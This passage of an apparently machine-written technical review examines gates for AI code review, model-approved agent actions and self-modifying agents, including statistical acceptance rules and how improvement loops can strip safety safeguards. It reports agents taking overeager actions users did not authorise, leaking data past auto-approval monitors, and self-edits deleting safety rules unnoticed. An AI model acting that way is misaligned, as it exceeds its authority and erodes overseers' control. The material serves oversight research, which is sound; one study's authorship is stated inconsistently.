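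Cloudflare also claims "impressive accuracy" but doesn't publish a rate of wrong findings or missed defects, and no outside check supports the claim. It says the security reviewer has the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but its own figures for the code quality reviewer work out to 8.6%. Cloudflare says the system can't yet replace human review and is weak on architecture, effects on other systems and bugs that depend on timing.

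### What a low rate of wrong findings leaves out

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) describes a reviewer that comments on pull requests (GitHub's term for merge requests) but leaves approval to a person. A team of agents looks for bugs, checks them to remove false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25, while Cloudflare's typically takes under four minutes and costs about a dollar.

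If Anthropic's reviewer crashes or finds nothing, the change still needs a person's approval. The gate is therefore formally default-reject, but whether it works that way depends on how carefully the person reads a change that the reviewer hasn't criticised.

Anthropic runs the reviewer on nearly all its own pull requests and says 54% of them now receive substantive comments, up from 16% before. It doesn't say how many of those comments people wrote, so the increase may come largely from the reviewer and doesn't show that people are reading more closely. The reviewer reports issues on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 per change, and on 31% of changes of under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5.

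Anthropic also reports that engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This figure doesn't measure missed defects, because the findings include only what the agents report. If a set of changes contained 50 bugs and the agents reported ten of them with no false alarms, engineers would mark 0% of the findings as incorrect even though the agents had missed 80% of the bugs. The figure may also understate false alarms, since engineers can ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

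Whoever builds a reviewer can lower this percentage by having it report only its highest-confidence findings. OpenAI says it gave up some recall (the share of real defects found) in its own code reviewer to reduce false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that raises too many. Measuring missed defects requires testing the reviewer on changes with known bugs. In the laboratory benchmarks described earlier, which used this method, even the best reviewers missed more than a fifth of the bugs. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for missed defects, and its percentages are company claims without an outside check.

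### When people can't keep up

Leaving the final decision to people helps only if they have time to make it. The best field evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

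In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The table shows how review changed over the study period.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
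|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

By the end of the study, about a third of pull requests had no human review, and most of the rest had only a silent approval. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Late in the study, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

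The overall delay fell because fewer pull requests received human comments, not because careful review got faster. Among those that did receive them, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the increase in volume.

The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed about the same. This is weak evidence about quality, because the company had changed how it reviewed them, and a more lenient process can approve worse code at the same rate. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, are better evidence because they happen after the merge. If automated review had let in many changes that broke things immediately, reverts should have become more common. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly instead, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

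But a revert happens only when someone notices a problem, traces it to a change and undoes that change instead of fixing it. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

The study found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This measure would miss fixes by other people and bugs that took longer to appear. The study also had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain. A developer choosing a gate would most want to know whether changes without human review were undone more often than the others, but the revert rate doesn't show this.

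The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target to meet, so it may not be typical. Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

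Adding a model reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce the burden on developers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who had adopted AI review were no less likely than others to have difficulty keeping up. It also quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gave its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

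### Letting a model approve an agent's actions

Coding agents also need permission for risky actions, such as deleting files or sending data to an outside server. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can now get that permission from a model instead of a person. The table shows error rates that the companies published in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic) and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (OpenAI; Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). An "overeager" action goes beyond what the user authorised, and a prompt injection is a hostile instruction hidden in material the agent reads.

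| System | Test cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 actions from ordinary use at Anthropic | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| | 52 real overeager actions | Allowed 17% |
| | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Allowed 5.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | Allowed 9.7% |
| | Synthetic prompt injections | Allowed 0.7% |

The 17% is the most relevant of these figures because it comes from real mistakes by agents, but it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. The results for the two systems aren't directly comparable because each company used its own test cases.

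Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change by comparing auto mode with human approval. Users approve 97% of permission requests, so human approval is often close to a default-accept gate. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. However, the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also designed the comparison and sells the product, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

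Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the system. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the system also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand account of another stress test, reports that 81% of the actions that should have been stopped went ahead. This figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the test varied how precise the users' requests were and a Claude model did the initial labelling.

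Auto mode also allows some actions without review by the model. For example, an agent can edit any file in its project folder, because people can inspect the edits later through version control. This is sensible for ordinary coding, but a self-modifying agent whose own code is in that folder could rewrite itself without any check when it makes the edit.

Both systems limit repeated attempts. Claude Code hands the decision back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and shuts the agent down if no user is present. Codex also stops after repeated denials. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

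### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic has also used its own models to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The estimated share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to an index the company published in September and Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The definition comes from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which calls the scale's underlying list of research tasks a first attempt. Anthropic's models rated the work from Slack messages and other internal records, which may not show how much direction people gave elsewhere. The ratings could be too high or too low, and no outside check of them has been published.

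There is some reason to want an outside check of the ratings. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic assessment of research automation and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support it, partly because of problems with a staff survey. The new index uses work records, so that criticism doesn't apply to it directly. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, which could allow them to check the ratings.

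Anthropic also says that a monitor screens every action its research agents take. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is at least 21,000 blocks. The low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor was lenient. A second system reviews the agents' work afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

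## How much evidence should a gate require before a change is kept?

Many self-modifying agents use a greedy gate, which keeps any change that scores higher than the current version on a set of test questions. A higher score can be due to luck, and an agent that compares hundreds of changes on the same small test set has hundreds of opportunities to keep a change that doesn't help.

### How a useless change gets in

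Suppose a change makes the agent neither better nor worse. It will still alter some answers, so the new version solves a few questions that the old one missed and misses a few that the old one solved. The new version is then as likely to score higher as to score lower. If the chance of a tie is π, a greedy gate accepts the change with probability:

(1 − π)/2

The result depends on how many questions only one of the two versions gets right. The last column of the table shows a harmful change, where the new version gets 60% of those questions wrong on average.

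| Questions that separate the versions | Chance of a tie (useless change) | Useless change accepted | Harmful change accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 38% | 17% |
| 40 | 13% | 44% | 7% |
| 100 | 8% | 46% | 2% |

A larger test set keeps out more harmful changes, but it lets in slightly more useless ones because ties become rarer. If an agent proposed 100 useless changes and each one gave different results from the current version on ten questions, a greedy gate would keep about 38 of them.

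*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares how a self-modifying agent selects changes with p-hacking, in which a researcher tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports whichever look significant. The agent likewise tests many changes to itself and keeps whichever seem to help. Each kept change, even one that only looked better by chance, becomes part of the version that proposes the next change.

### The lucky score becomes the score to beat

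Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much this process inflates an agent's score in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote four new instructions, and a greedy gate kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the gate never used.

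The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task. After 11 to 20 rounds, the gap between the gate's score and accuracy on unused questions had grown by 13.6 percentage points in runs that used 16 test questions, 7.2 points with 64 questions, and 1.7 points with 256.

A lucky score can also block later improvements. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), an agent's accepted versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the gate chose them, but only 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 on a retest. In another run, one unusually lucky score set the bar so high that the gate rejected the next eight candidates, although their scores were within the noise. The researchers' remedy was to retest each new version after accepting it and use the fresh score as the bar. This takes extra test runs and doesn't undo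 a bad acceptance, but it stops one lucky result from distorting every later comparison.

Retesting can also reduce exaggeration in progress reports. Hu and Tang found that testing the starting and current versions on 64 unused questions removed the exaggeration on average, though a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

### PACE: making a change win a bet

PACE, which ZayxShawn published in June 2026, replaces the greedy rule with a bet on each change.

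1. Run the old and new versions on the same question.
2. Discard the question if both versions are right or both are wrong.
3. Start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 when only the new version is right (a win) and by 0.5 when only the old version is right (a loss).
4. Accept the change as soon as the stake reaches 20. Reject it if the questions run out first.

Testing both versions on the same questions keeps either one from scoring higher just because its questions were easier. Eight straight wins are enough to keep the change, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, while seven give only about 17.1. Each loss raises the number of wins required.

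| Losses | Wins needed for acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 25 |

A threshold of 20 gives a useless change at most a 5% chance of being accepted. A bet on a useless change is equally likely to win or lose, so the stake's average value stays at 1. If the stake reached 20 more than one time in 20, its average would be above 1. The 5% limit holds even though the gate checks the stake after every question. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone checks it repeatedly and stops when the result looks good.

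The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to a whole run. If an agent proposed 100 useless changes, PACE could accept up to five on average. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee covers one fixed candidate on fresh questions, so a developer loses it by picking the best of several candidates before the test or by reusing the questions in later rounds. ZayxShawn's experiments reused 40 questions throughout, and the paper treats the effect of reuse as an empirical question outside the proof.

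In one experiment, the agents answered school mathematics questions with some randomness, and no large improvement was available. The table counts an accepted change as false if accuracy on a separate set of 120 questions stayed the same or fell.

| Model | Changes kept per run, greedy | False | Effect on accuracy | Changes kept per run, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
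| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.3 | 100% | None | 0.0 |

The greedy gate clearly kept changing the agents for no good reason, but the evidence that this made them worse is weaker. Each row is an average of three runs, and the 3.1-point loss has a standard deviation of 7 points. The 3B model lost nothing, although every change it kept was false.

In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the agent's prompt and let the proposer find and remove it. PACE accepted only that removal in all five runs with each model. The greedy gate accepted an average of three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them were false. With the 1.5B model, both gates raised accuracy by 57 points. With the 3B model, PACE raised it by 74 points and the greedy gate by 54, but the greedy results varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

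An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did equally well on the planted instruction. The main benefit seems to come from requiring clear evidence, and the betting method mostly reduces the amount of testing. PACE used about 18% fewer test questions than the greedy gate because it could stop early.

These are small experiments by a single independent researcher. They cover models from one family, with at most 3 billion parameters each, and the agents could edit only their prompts. The planted instruction was also so damaging that almost any sensible test would have detected its removal.

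### Does a stricter gate produce a better agent?

Hu and Tang's results suggest that a stricter gate may not help. They saw the same kind of decline as ZayxShawn in their early runs, but it didn't recur in a larger, preregistered study. In that study, neither of two stricter gates beat the greedy one over whole runs. One gate chose the best candidate on half the questions and required it to also win on the other half. The other set its threshold using a pilot run that measured how often proposals helped.

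One possible reason is that a greedy gate with a reused test set is stricter than it looks. After the gate accepts a change because of a lucky score, new candidates have to beat that inflated score, which keeps out many bad changes along with some good ones. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this, but their experiment didn't isolate the cause.

Useless changes also do no harm to accuracy, by definition. If a gate's only aim is to raise expected accuracy in the next round, the evidence it needs depends on the proposer and the test. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposal, *s* the standard deviation of those effects, and *e* the standard deviation of the measurement noise. When the noise is independent for each candidate and everything follows a bell curve, the best rule is to accept the top candidate if its measured gain exceeds:

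−μ*e*²/*s*²

Suppose the average proposal lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the standard deviation is 3 points for true effects and 5 points for measurement noise. The gate should then require a measured gain of about 5.6 points. With four times as many test questions, the noise falls to 2.5 points and the required gain to 1.4. If the average proposal neither helps nor harms (μ = 0), the greedy gate is the best choice.

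This calculation leaves out harms that the score doesn't measure. Every useless edit makes an agent longer and harder to inspect, and it may change behaviour that nobody tests, including safeguards. These harms are a reason to use a strict gate even if it doesn't raise accuracy.

### An error limit for the whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of even one false acceptance in a run. Its gate divides a total error allowance among the candidates it tests. With a total of 0.05, candidate number *k* can receive 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)), and these amounts never add up to more than the total. The table shows what this would require if the gate used PACE's bets.

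| Candidate | Error allowed | Stake required | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any candidate under PACE | 5% | 20 | 8 |
| 1st | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 120 | 12 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 |

An overall limit on false acceptances quickly makes real improvements harder to accept. In one of the simulations by Wu and colleagues, a change that won 55% of its comparisons had a 28.7% chance of acceptance at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the level allowed for the tenth candidate. Over whole simulated runs, the overall limit led to fewer false acceptances than testing each candidate at 5%, but it also produced worse agents and used more test questions. Nearly all of the false acceptances it prevented were of useless rather than harmful changes.

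In a simulation where agents adjusted the settings of a numerical method, a quick check on eight examples accepted at least one bad change in 76.5% of runs. Two stricter gates accepted no bad changes in any of the 2,000 runs and produced slightly better final settings, but they required more than eight times as much testing. When the simulation required more accurate answers, the quick check made no mistakes, so the extra testing had no benefit.

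Wu and colleagues also tried their gate on an image classifier that was choosing its own learning rate. A lower rate improved accuracy by 11.9 points on new test images, and the gate accepted it. The next reduction looked 0.4 points better during development, but the gain disappeared in the confirmation test and the gate rejected it. An ordinary 5% test would have made the same decision, so this run is better evidence for confirming results on fresh data than for the overall limit.

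*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds gates of this kind into a complete agent architecture and logs each decision against a fixed error allowance. ZayxShawn rejected a correction across rounds because the version tested was so cautious that it sometimes missed the planted improvement. The better choice depends on whether one bad acceptance is serious enough to justify losing several good ones.

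### The cost in small gains

Strict gates reject many real improvements because small gains are hard to distinguish from noise. On PACE's 40 questions, a candidate must win at least eight more questions than it loses, a gain of 20 percentage points. When ZayxShawn planted a milder problem whose removal would add about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average. The greedy gate gained all 18, but 17% of the changes it accepted were harmful.

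More questions don't always help PACE, because its bets are large. A change that wins 60% of the questions on which the two versions' results differ is a real improvement, but six wins and four losses multiply the stake by 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 0.71, so the stake tends to shrink as the test goes on. Even with unlimited questions, PACE would have at most about a 49% chance of accepting this change. The stake tends to grow only if the win rate exceeds 63%.

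Smaller bets fix this. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the same six wins and four losses raise the stake by 22%. But an excellent change would then need 17 straight wins instead of eight. In one of their experiments, Wu and colleagues split the stake among four bet sizes instead of choosing one.

A fixed-size paired test needs many questions to detect small gains. Suppose the two versions get different results on a tenth of the questions, and the gate uses a 5% significance level. To accept a true gain of 5 points 80% of the time, the gate needs about 240 questions. A gain of 2 points takes about 1,500, and a gain of 1 point about 6,200. An agent that improves in small steps may need too many questions to confirm most of those steps individually.

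### A hidden test set in Recursive Self-Editing

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, were lenient about small gains but protected the test set carefully. Their system, SELFWRITE, lets Qwen3.8-27B edit its own weights without ordinary training. In each round, the model answers 500 mathematics problems and examines its answers and internal activity. Eight separate sessions of the model then each write a program that makes a limited change to the weights.

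The system tests each change on 500 hidden problems, with four answers per problem, and a program compares the answers with the known solutions. The model's own judgement never decides what to keep. In later rounds, the model sees the number and IDs of the hidden problems that each earlier change fixed or broke, but never the problems or their solutions. The system merges the change with the largest gain, if that gain is above zero. The edited model then writes the next round of changes.

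Over five rounds the gains were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and zero percentage points. The gain of 0.10 is two more correct answers out of 2,000, which could easily be luck, especially for the best of up to eight candidates. The gate was therefore still greedy. The model couldn't write changes to fit the hidden problems, but the gate could keep a change that scored well on them by luck.

Zhang and Li also tested the first and last versions on 500 problems not used for selection. Accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, a gain of 1.45 points, compared with 2.50 on the gate's problems. Selection would produce a gap like this, although sampling noise in either set could contribute. The remaining gain suggests that some of the small edits were useful, and a strict gate might have rejected all of them. But this was one run, and 1.45 points is only 29 answers.

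### What a higher average can hide

A change can raise an agent's average score while breaking tasks that the agent used to do well. If it fixes 12 questions and breaks 11, a greedy gate sees a gain of one. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, proposed a gate in September that counts the two groups separately. It tests edits to a skill document, a set of written instructions that an agent consults while it works. To accept an edit, the gate requires that:

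- the edit fixes more questions than it breaks, even after each broken question counts λ times, where λ is at least 1
- the balance of fixed and broken questions is too favourable to be a likely result of chance
- the edit breaks no more than a set share of the questions that the current version solves.

With λ = 1, an edit that fixes five questions and breaks three doesn't pass, because a useless edit would do at least that well 36% of the time. A useless edit would fix eight and break none only 0.4% of the time.

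Wang, Xia and colleagues compared SAGE with a greedy gate on five benchmarks, using four language models and the same method of proposing edits. The table shows the range of results across the models. A "broken" question is one the agent solved before an accepted edit and missed afterward.

| Benchmark | Solved questions broken, greedy | Solved questions broken, SAGE | Average advantage of SAGE in final score |
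|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 27.5% to 39.4% | 0% | 15.4 points |
| OfficeQA | 38.7% to 45.6% | 0% | 12.8 points |
| ALFWorld | 2.5% to 9.6% | 0% to 5.1% | 6.8 points |
| SearchQA | 2.4% to 5.9% | 1.3% to 3.7% | 6.0 points |
| SpreadsheetBench | 13.5% to 20.2% | 0% | 2.6 points |

A gate that accepted no edits would also break nothing, so the final scores are more informative. SAGE scored higher in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 8.7 points. Comparing individual questions without the significance test accounted for 6.2 of those points, so checking for broken questions apparently mattered more than the test.

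This may help explain why Hu and Tang found no benefit from stricter gates, since the two they compared with the greedy gate over whole runs used only the net gain. But the studies also used different models and tasks, and SAGE's results are reported without a margin of error. SAGE's developers had to tune its three settings on separate data. As with PACE, its statistical guarantee covers one comparison, not a run that keeps reusing the same questions.

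SAGE limits only the damage it observes, which may be less than the true damage. An edit that breaks none of 20 solved questions could still break up to 14% of similar questions, at 95% confidence. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a stricter rule that allows for this uncertainty by accepting a change only if a low estimate of the gain is large enough and a high estimate of the damage is small enough.

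### Replaying cases that used to work

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for agents that write new rules for themselves after a failure. It checks for damage while the agent is doing ordinary work. With the new rule in force, the harness replays up to three cases of that failure and up to two "protected" cases in which the agent had done something well. It keeps the rule if at least one failure improves by 0.05 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, and no measured score in any replayed case falls by 0.05 or more.

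Across 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules. Replay rejected 383 of them. Of those, 211 (55%) had improved the original failure but damaged a protected case, and the other 172 hadn't fixed the problem they were written for. Replay approved another 420 rules, so about a third of the rules that fixed their own problem caused detectable damage elsewhere. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept those 211 damaging rules.

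The true share could be higher or lower. Two protected cases can reveal only a small part of the damage a rule might do. But agents behave differently from run to run, so a fall of 0.05 could be noise, and Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict.

When replay wasn't possible, the harness used a weaker test. This test had no protected cases to check, and it kept a rule if the original failure became less common over the next three sessions. If there was no earlier record of the failure, the harness assumed it had happened every time, which made an improvement easy to show. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks where replay was unavailable, this test rejected no rules in four runs.

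Agents with the harness completed more of their work in all 16 comparisons with ordinary agents, but only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. The experiment also lacked a version that kept every proposed rule, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

A gate that tests one change at a time can miss harm that rules cause only in combination, however much evidence it requires. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, the advantage of one GPT-5.6 Luna agent fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the run to −0.016 in the last. Over the same period, its active rules grew from 13 to 70, and each had passed the gate. The rules may have contradicted one another or crowded out more useful information. The harness also retested the full set of rules on stored cases, but this didn't prevent the decline.

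### A good agent may have poor descendants

All these gates measure an agent's current performance, which only roughly predicts how well its descendants will do. Wang and colleagues tested this link in their work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a system that explores many lines of coding agents. The scores that two earlier systems used to choose parents had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with the best result any descendant later achieved.

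The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates an agent by the share of attempted tasks that the agent and all its descendants, combined, solved. A mediocre agent with successful descendants therefore gets a high rating. To test this measure fairly, the researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant. The correlation was then 0.78 on a set of SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot.

Those figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the correlation was 0.87 on Polyglot but 0.51 on SWE-bench, only slightly better than the earlier systems' 0.41 and 0.44. The new system's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, two tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3%, though its search took less than half the computing time.

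Requiring stronger evidence of a higher score can't solve this problem, because the score measures the wrong thing. A developer can instead keep lower-scoring versions in an archive, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and apply a strict gate only to the version used for real tasks.

### When a model decides who won

PACE can use a model judge's preferences instead of right and wrong answers. Its bets then protect against random variation in the verdicts, but not against bias.

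If a judge marks each answer as right or wrong and has the same error rates for both versions, its errors mainly hide real differences. The measured gain is the true gain multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, where TPR is the share of right answers the judge marks right and TNR is the share of wrong answers it marks wrong. A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would turn a true gain of 10 points into a measured gain of 2.1. If the noise stayed the same, the gate would need about 23 times as many questions to detect that gain as it would with a perfect judge.

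The problem is worse if the judge treats the two versions differently. Suppose half of each version's answers are wrong, and the judge rejects 70% of the old version's wrong answers but only 60% of the new version's, because those sound more convincing. The new version will score 5 points higher although it gets no more answers right. With enough questions, it will pass any of these statistical tests.

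A biased judge can satisfy PACE quickly. If two versions are equally good but the judge picks the new one for its tone in 75% of the pairs that aren't ties, the stake will typically reach 20 after about 23 such pairs. An equal bias toward the old version could keep out a real improvement indefinitely.

Tayebati and colleagues found a bias of this kind while developing their harness. The model judges penalised agents for using the harness's own read-only tools, and blamed those tools in 14% of the explanations sampled. They also gave 31 unjustified scores of zero. New instructions reduced the share of explanations blaming the tools to 0.17% and the number of unjustified zeros to one. Until then, a statistical gate would have treated the unfair penalties as real losses.

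Wu and colleagues likewise warn that an error allowance can't fix a badly chosen objective or an evaluator that has changed. Randomly swapping the order of the answers can turn a position bias into noise, which a paired test can handle. Swapping doesn't remove a preference for one version's tone, because the judge favors that version in either order. Someone has to check for that preference by comparing the judge's verdicts with known answers, or with human decisions on the pairs that decided the test.

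## Can a gate that accepts only improvements still remove safeguards?

A gate that requires strong evidence that a change helps can still let an agent delete its own safety rules. On most tasks a safety rule does nothing except use up time, so deleting it can be a real improvement by the gate's measure. Adding a test for harm doesn't fully solve the problem when several rules guard against the same harm. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measured how much protection agents lose in this way.

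Suppose an assistant keeps notes of several people's passwords. One safeguard is the owner's name on each note, and another is a rule that the assistant may use a noted password only if it matches the current user's own. Either is enough to stop the assistant from acting in someone else's account. If an edit deletes the names, the matching rule still prevents misuse, so tests find no new harm and the gate judges the edit on task success alone. This is what So and colleagues call a masked deletion, and they call the gradual loss of overlapping safeguards masked erosion. In effect, the gate is default-reject on task success but default-accept on safety, because it accepts an edit as safe when tests find no new harm.

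### Measuring the protection that remains

So and colleagues call a harness protected if the agent does harm in at most 5% of the tasks that tempt it to. The margin of a protected harness is the smallest number of further deletions that could push harm above 5%. If *T* is the current set of safeguards and *h*(*T*′) is the harm rate with a smaller set *T*′, then:

*m*(*T*) = the smallest |*T* ∖ *T*′| for which *h*(*T*′) > 0.05

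When the two password safeguards are the only ones in place, the margin is 2. A masked deletion reduces it to 1, although the agent behaves as safely as before.

The researchers used two environments with four written safeguards each, and measured harm for all 16 subsets of the four. In AppWorld, the harmful tasks include a note with another person's working password, which the agent never needs. In OpsSim, a simulated operations service, the agent clears out old entries, and the notes suggest shortcuts that would also delete entries still in use. Code checks the agent's actions for harm, without relying on a model's judgment.

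The table shows how often two models misused passwords in AppWorld with different safeguards. The Qwen figures come from 30 tasks and the DeepSeek figures from 60.

| Safeguards in the harness | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| Only the owner's name on each note | 0% | 13% |
| Only the matching rule | 1% | 60% |
| Only a check of the account after login | 42% | 40% |
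| Only an instruction never to act for someone else | 17% | 47% |
| None | 69% | 60% |

For DeepSeek, the main model in the experiments, either of the first two safeguards is enough alone to keep harm within the limit. The full set has a margin of 2, because deleting both of these safeguards leaves a harm rate of 5.8%, just over the limit. The margin depends partly on how the researchers counted harm, since the account check itself involves looking at the other person's account. If looking doesn't count as harm, the margin is 3, but the main results stay the same.

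So and colleagues then ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. A typical loop had eight rounds, and in each the gate compared the old and new versions on 40 tasks, about four of them harmful. In 393 of the loops, every proposed change deleted a randomly chosen safeguard. These loops therefore measure what gates let through, not how often agents propose such deletions.

In AppWorld, masked deletions caused new harm in 1.6% of harmful tasks, while deletions that left the agent unprotected did so in 42.2%. With four harmful tasks per round, a gate would detect a masked deletion about 6% of the time.

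### Deletions that pass by chance

Let *g* be the average gain in task success from deleting a safeguard, *n* the number of tasks in the batch, and σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on one task. The gain relative to the noise is:

*z* = *g*√*n* / σ

A greedy gate accepts the deletion with a probability of about Φ(*z*), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A paired test at the 5% level, which counts only tasks that only one of the two versions solves, accepts it with a probability of about Φ(*z* − 1.645). If the deletion makes no difference, *z* is 0, so the greedy gate accepts it almost half the time and the paired test about 5% of the time. If *z* is 3, the greedy gate accepts it about 99.9% of the time and the paired test about 91%.

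Deleting safeguards in AppWorld had little effect on DeepSeek's task success, with *z* always between −1.1 and 1.1. Greedy gates accepted 48% of these deletions, and the paired test accepted 4%. Five of the six greedy loops ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguards left, while all six paired loops stayed protected. The greedy gate accepted about 36% of edits that changed nothing, so noise explains most of its acceptances. The apparent gains didn't carry over to new tasks, where the final greedy agents solved 36%, compared with 40% for the original agent.

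The paired test slows this kind of loss but doesn't stop it. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, a loop using the paired test would have a 19% chance of being unprotected after 64 rounds and 77% after 200. The paired test also blocks useful changes. When So and colleagues tested both gates on an edit that really raised success by 7.5 points, the paired test accepted it in 8% of trials and the greedy gate in 96%.

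### Deletions that really help

Safeguards in OpsSim can reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent solves. When the agent had only three steps per task, DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. The most important safeguard was an instruction to ask an entry's owner before deleting it. For DeepSeek, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, only this safeguard was enough on its own. Yet the paired test accepted 15 of 20 proposals to remove it from the full set. With DeepSeek, 7 of 12 paired loops and 11 of 12 greedy loops lost protection.

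The agent solved more tasks without the safeguard, so the paired test made no statistical error here. Across the experiments, the test accepted 9 of the 292 deletions with a *z* below 1.645 and 46 of the 92 with a higher *z*.

The researchers varied how much the ask-first rule hindered the agent. They first gave the agent a fourth step, so that the safeguards no longer hindered it, and then had the owner fail to answer in some tasks. The table shows how many paired loops lost protection.

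| Ordinary tasks lost to the rule | 20 tasks per batch | 40 tasks per batch | 120 tasks per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not run | 0 of 6 | Not run |
| 3% | Not run | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8% | Not run | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Not run |
| 32% | Not run | 4 of 6 | Not run |

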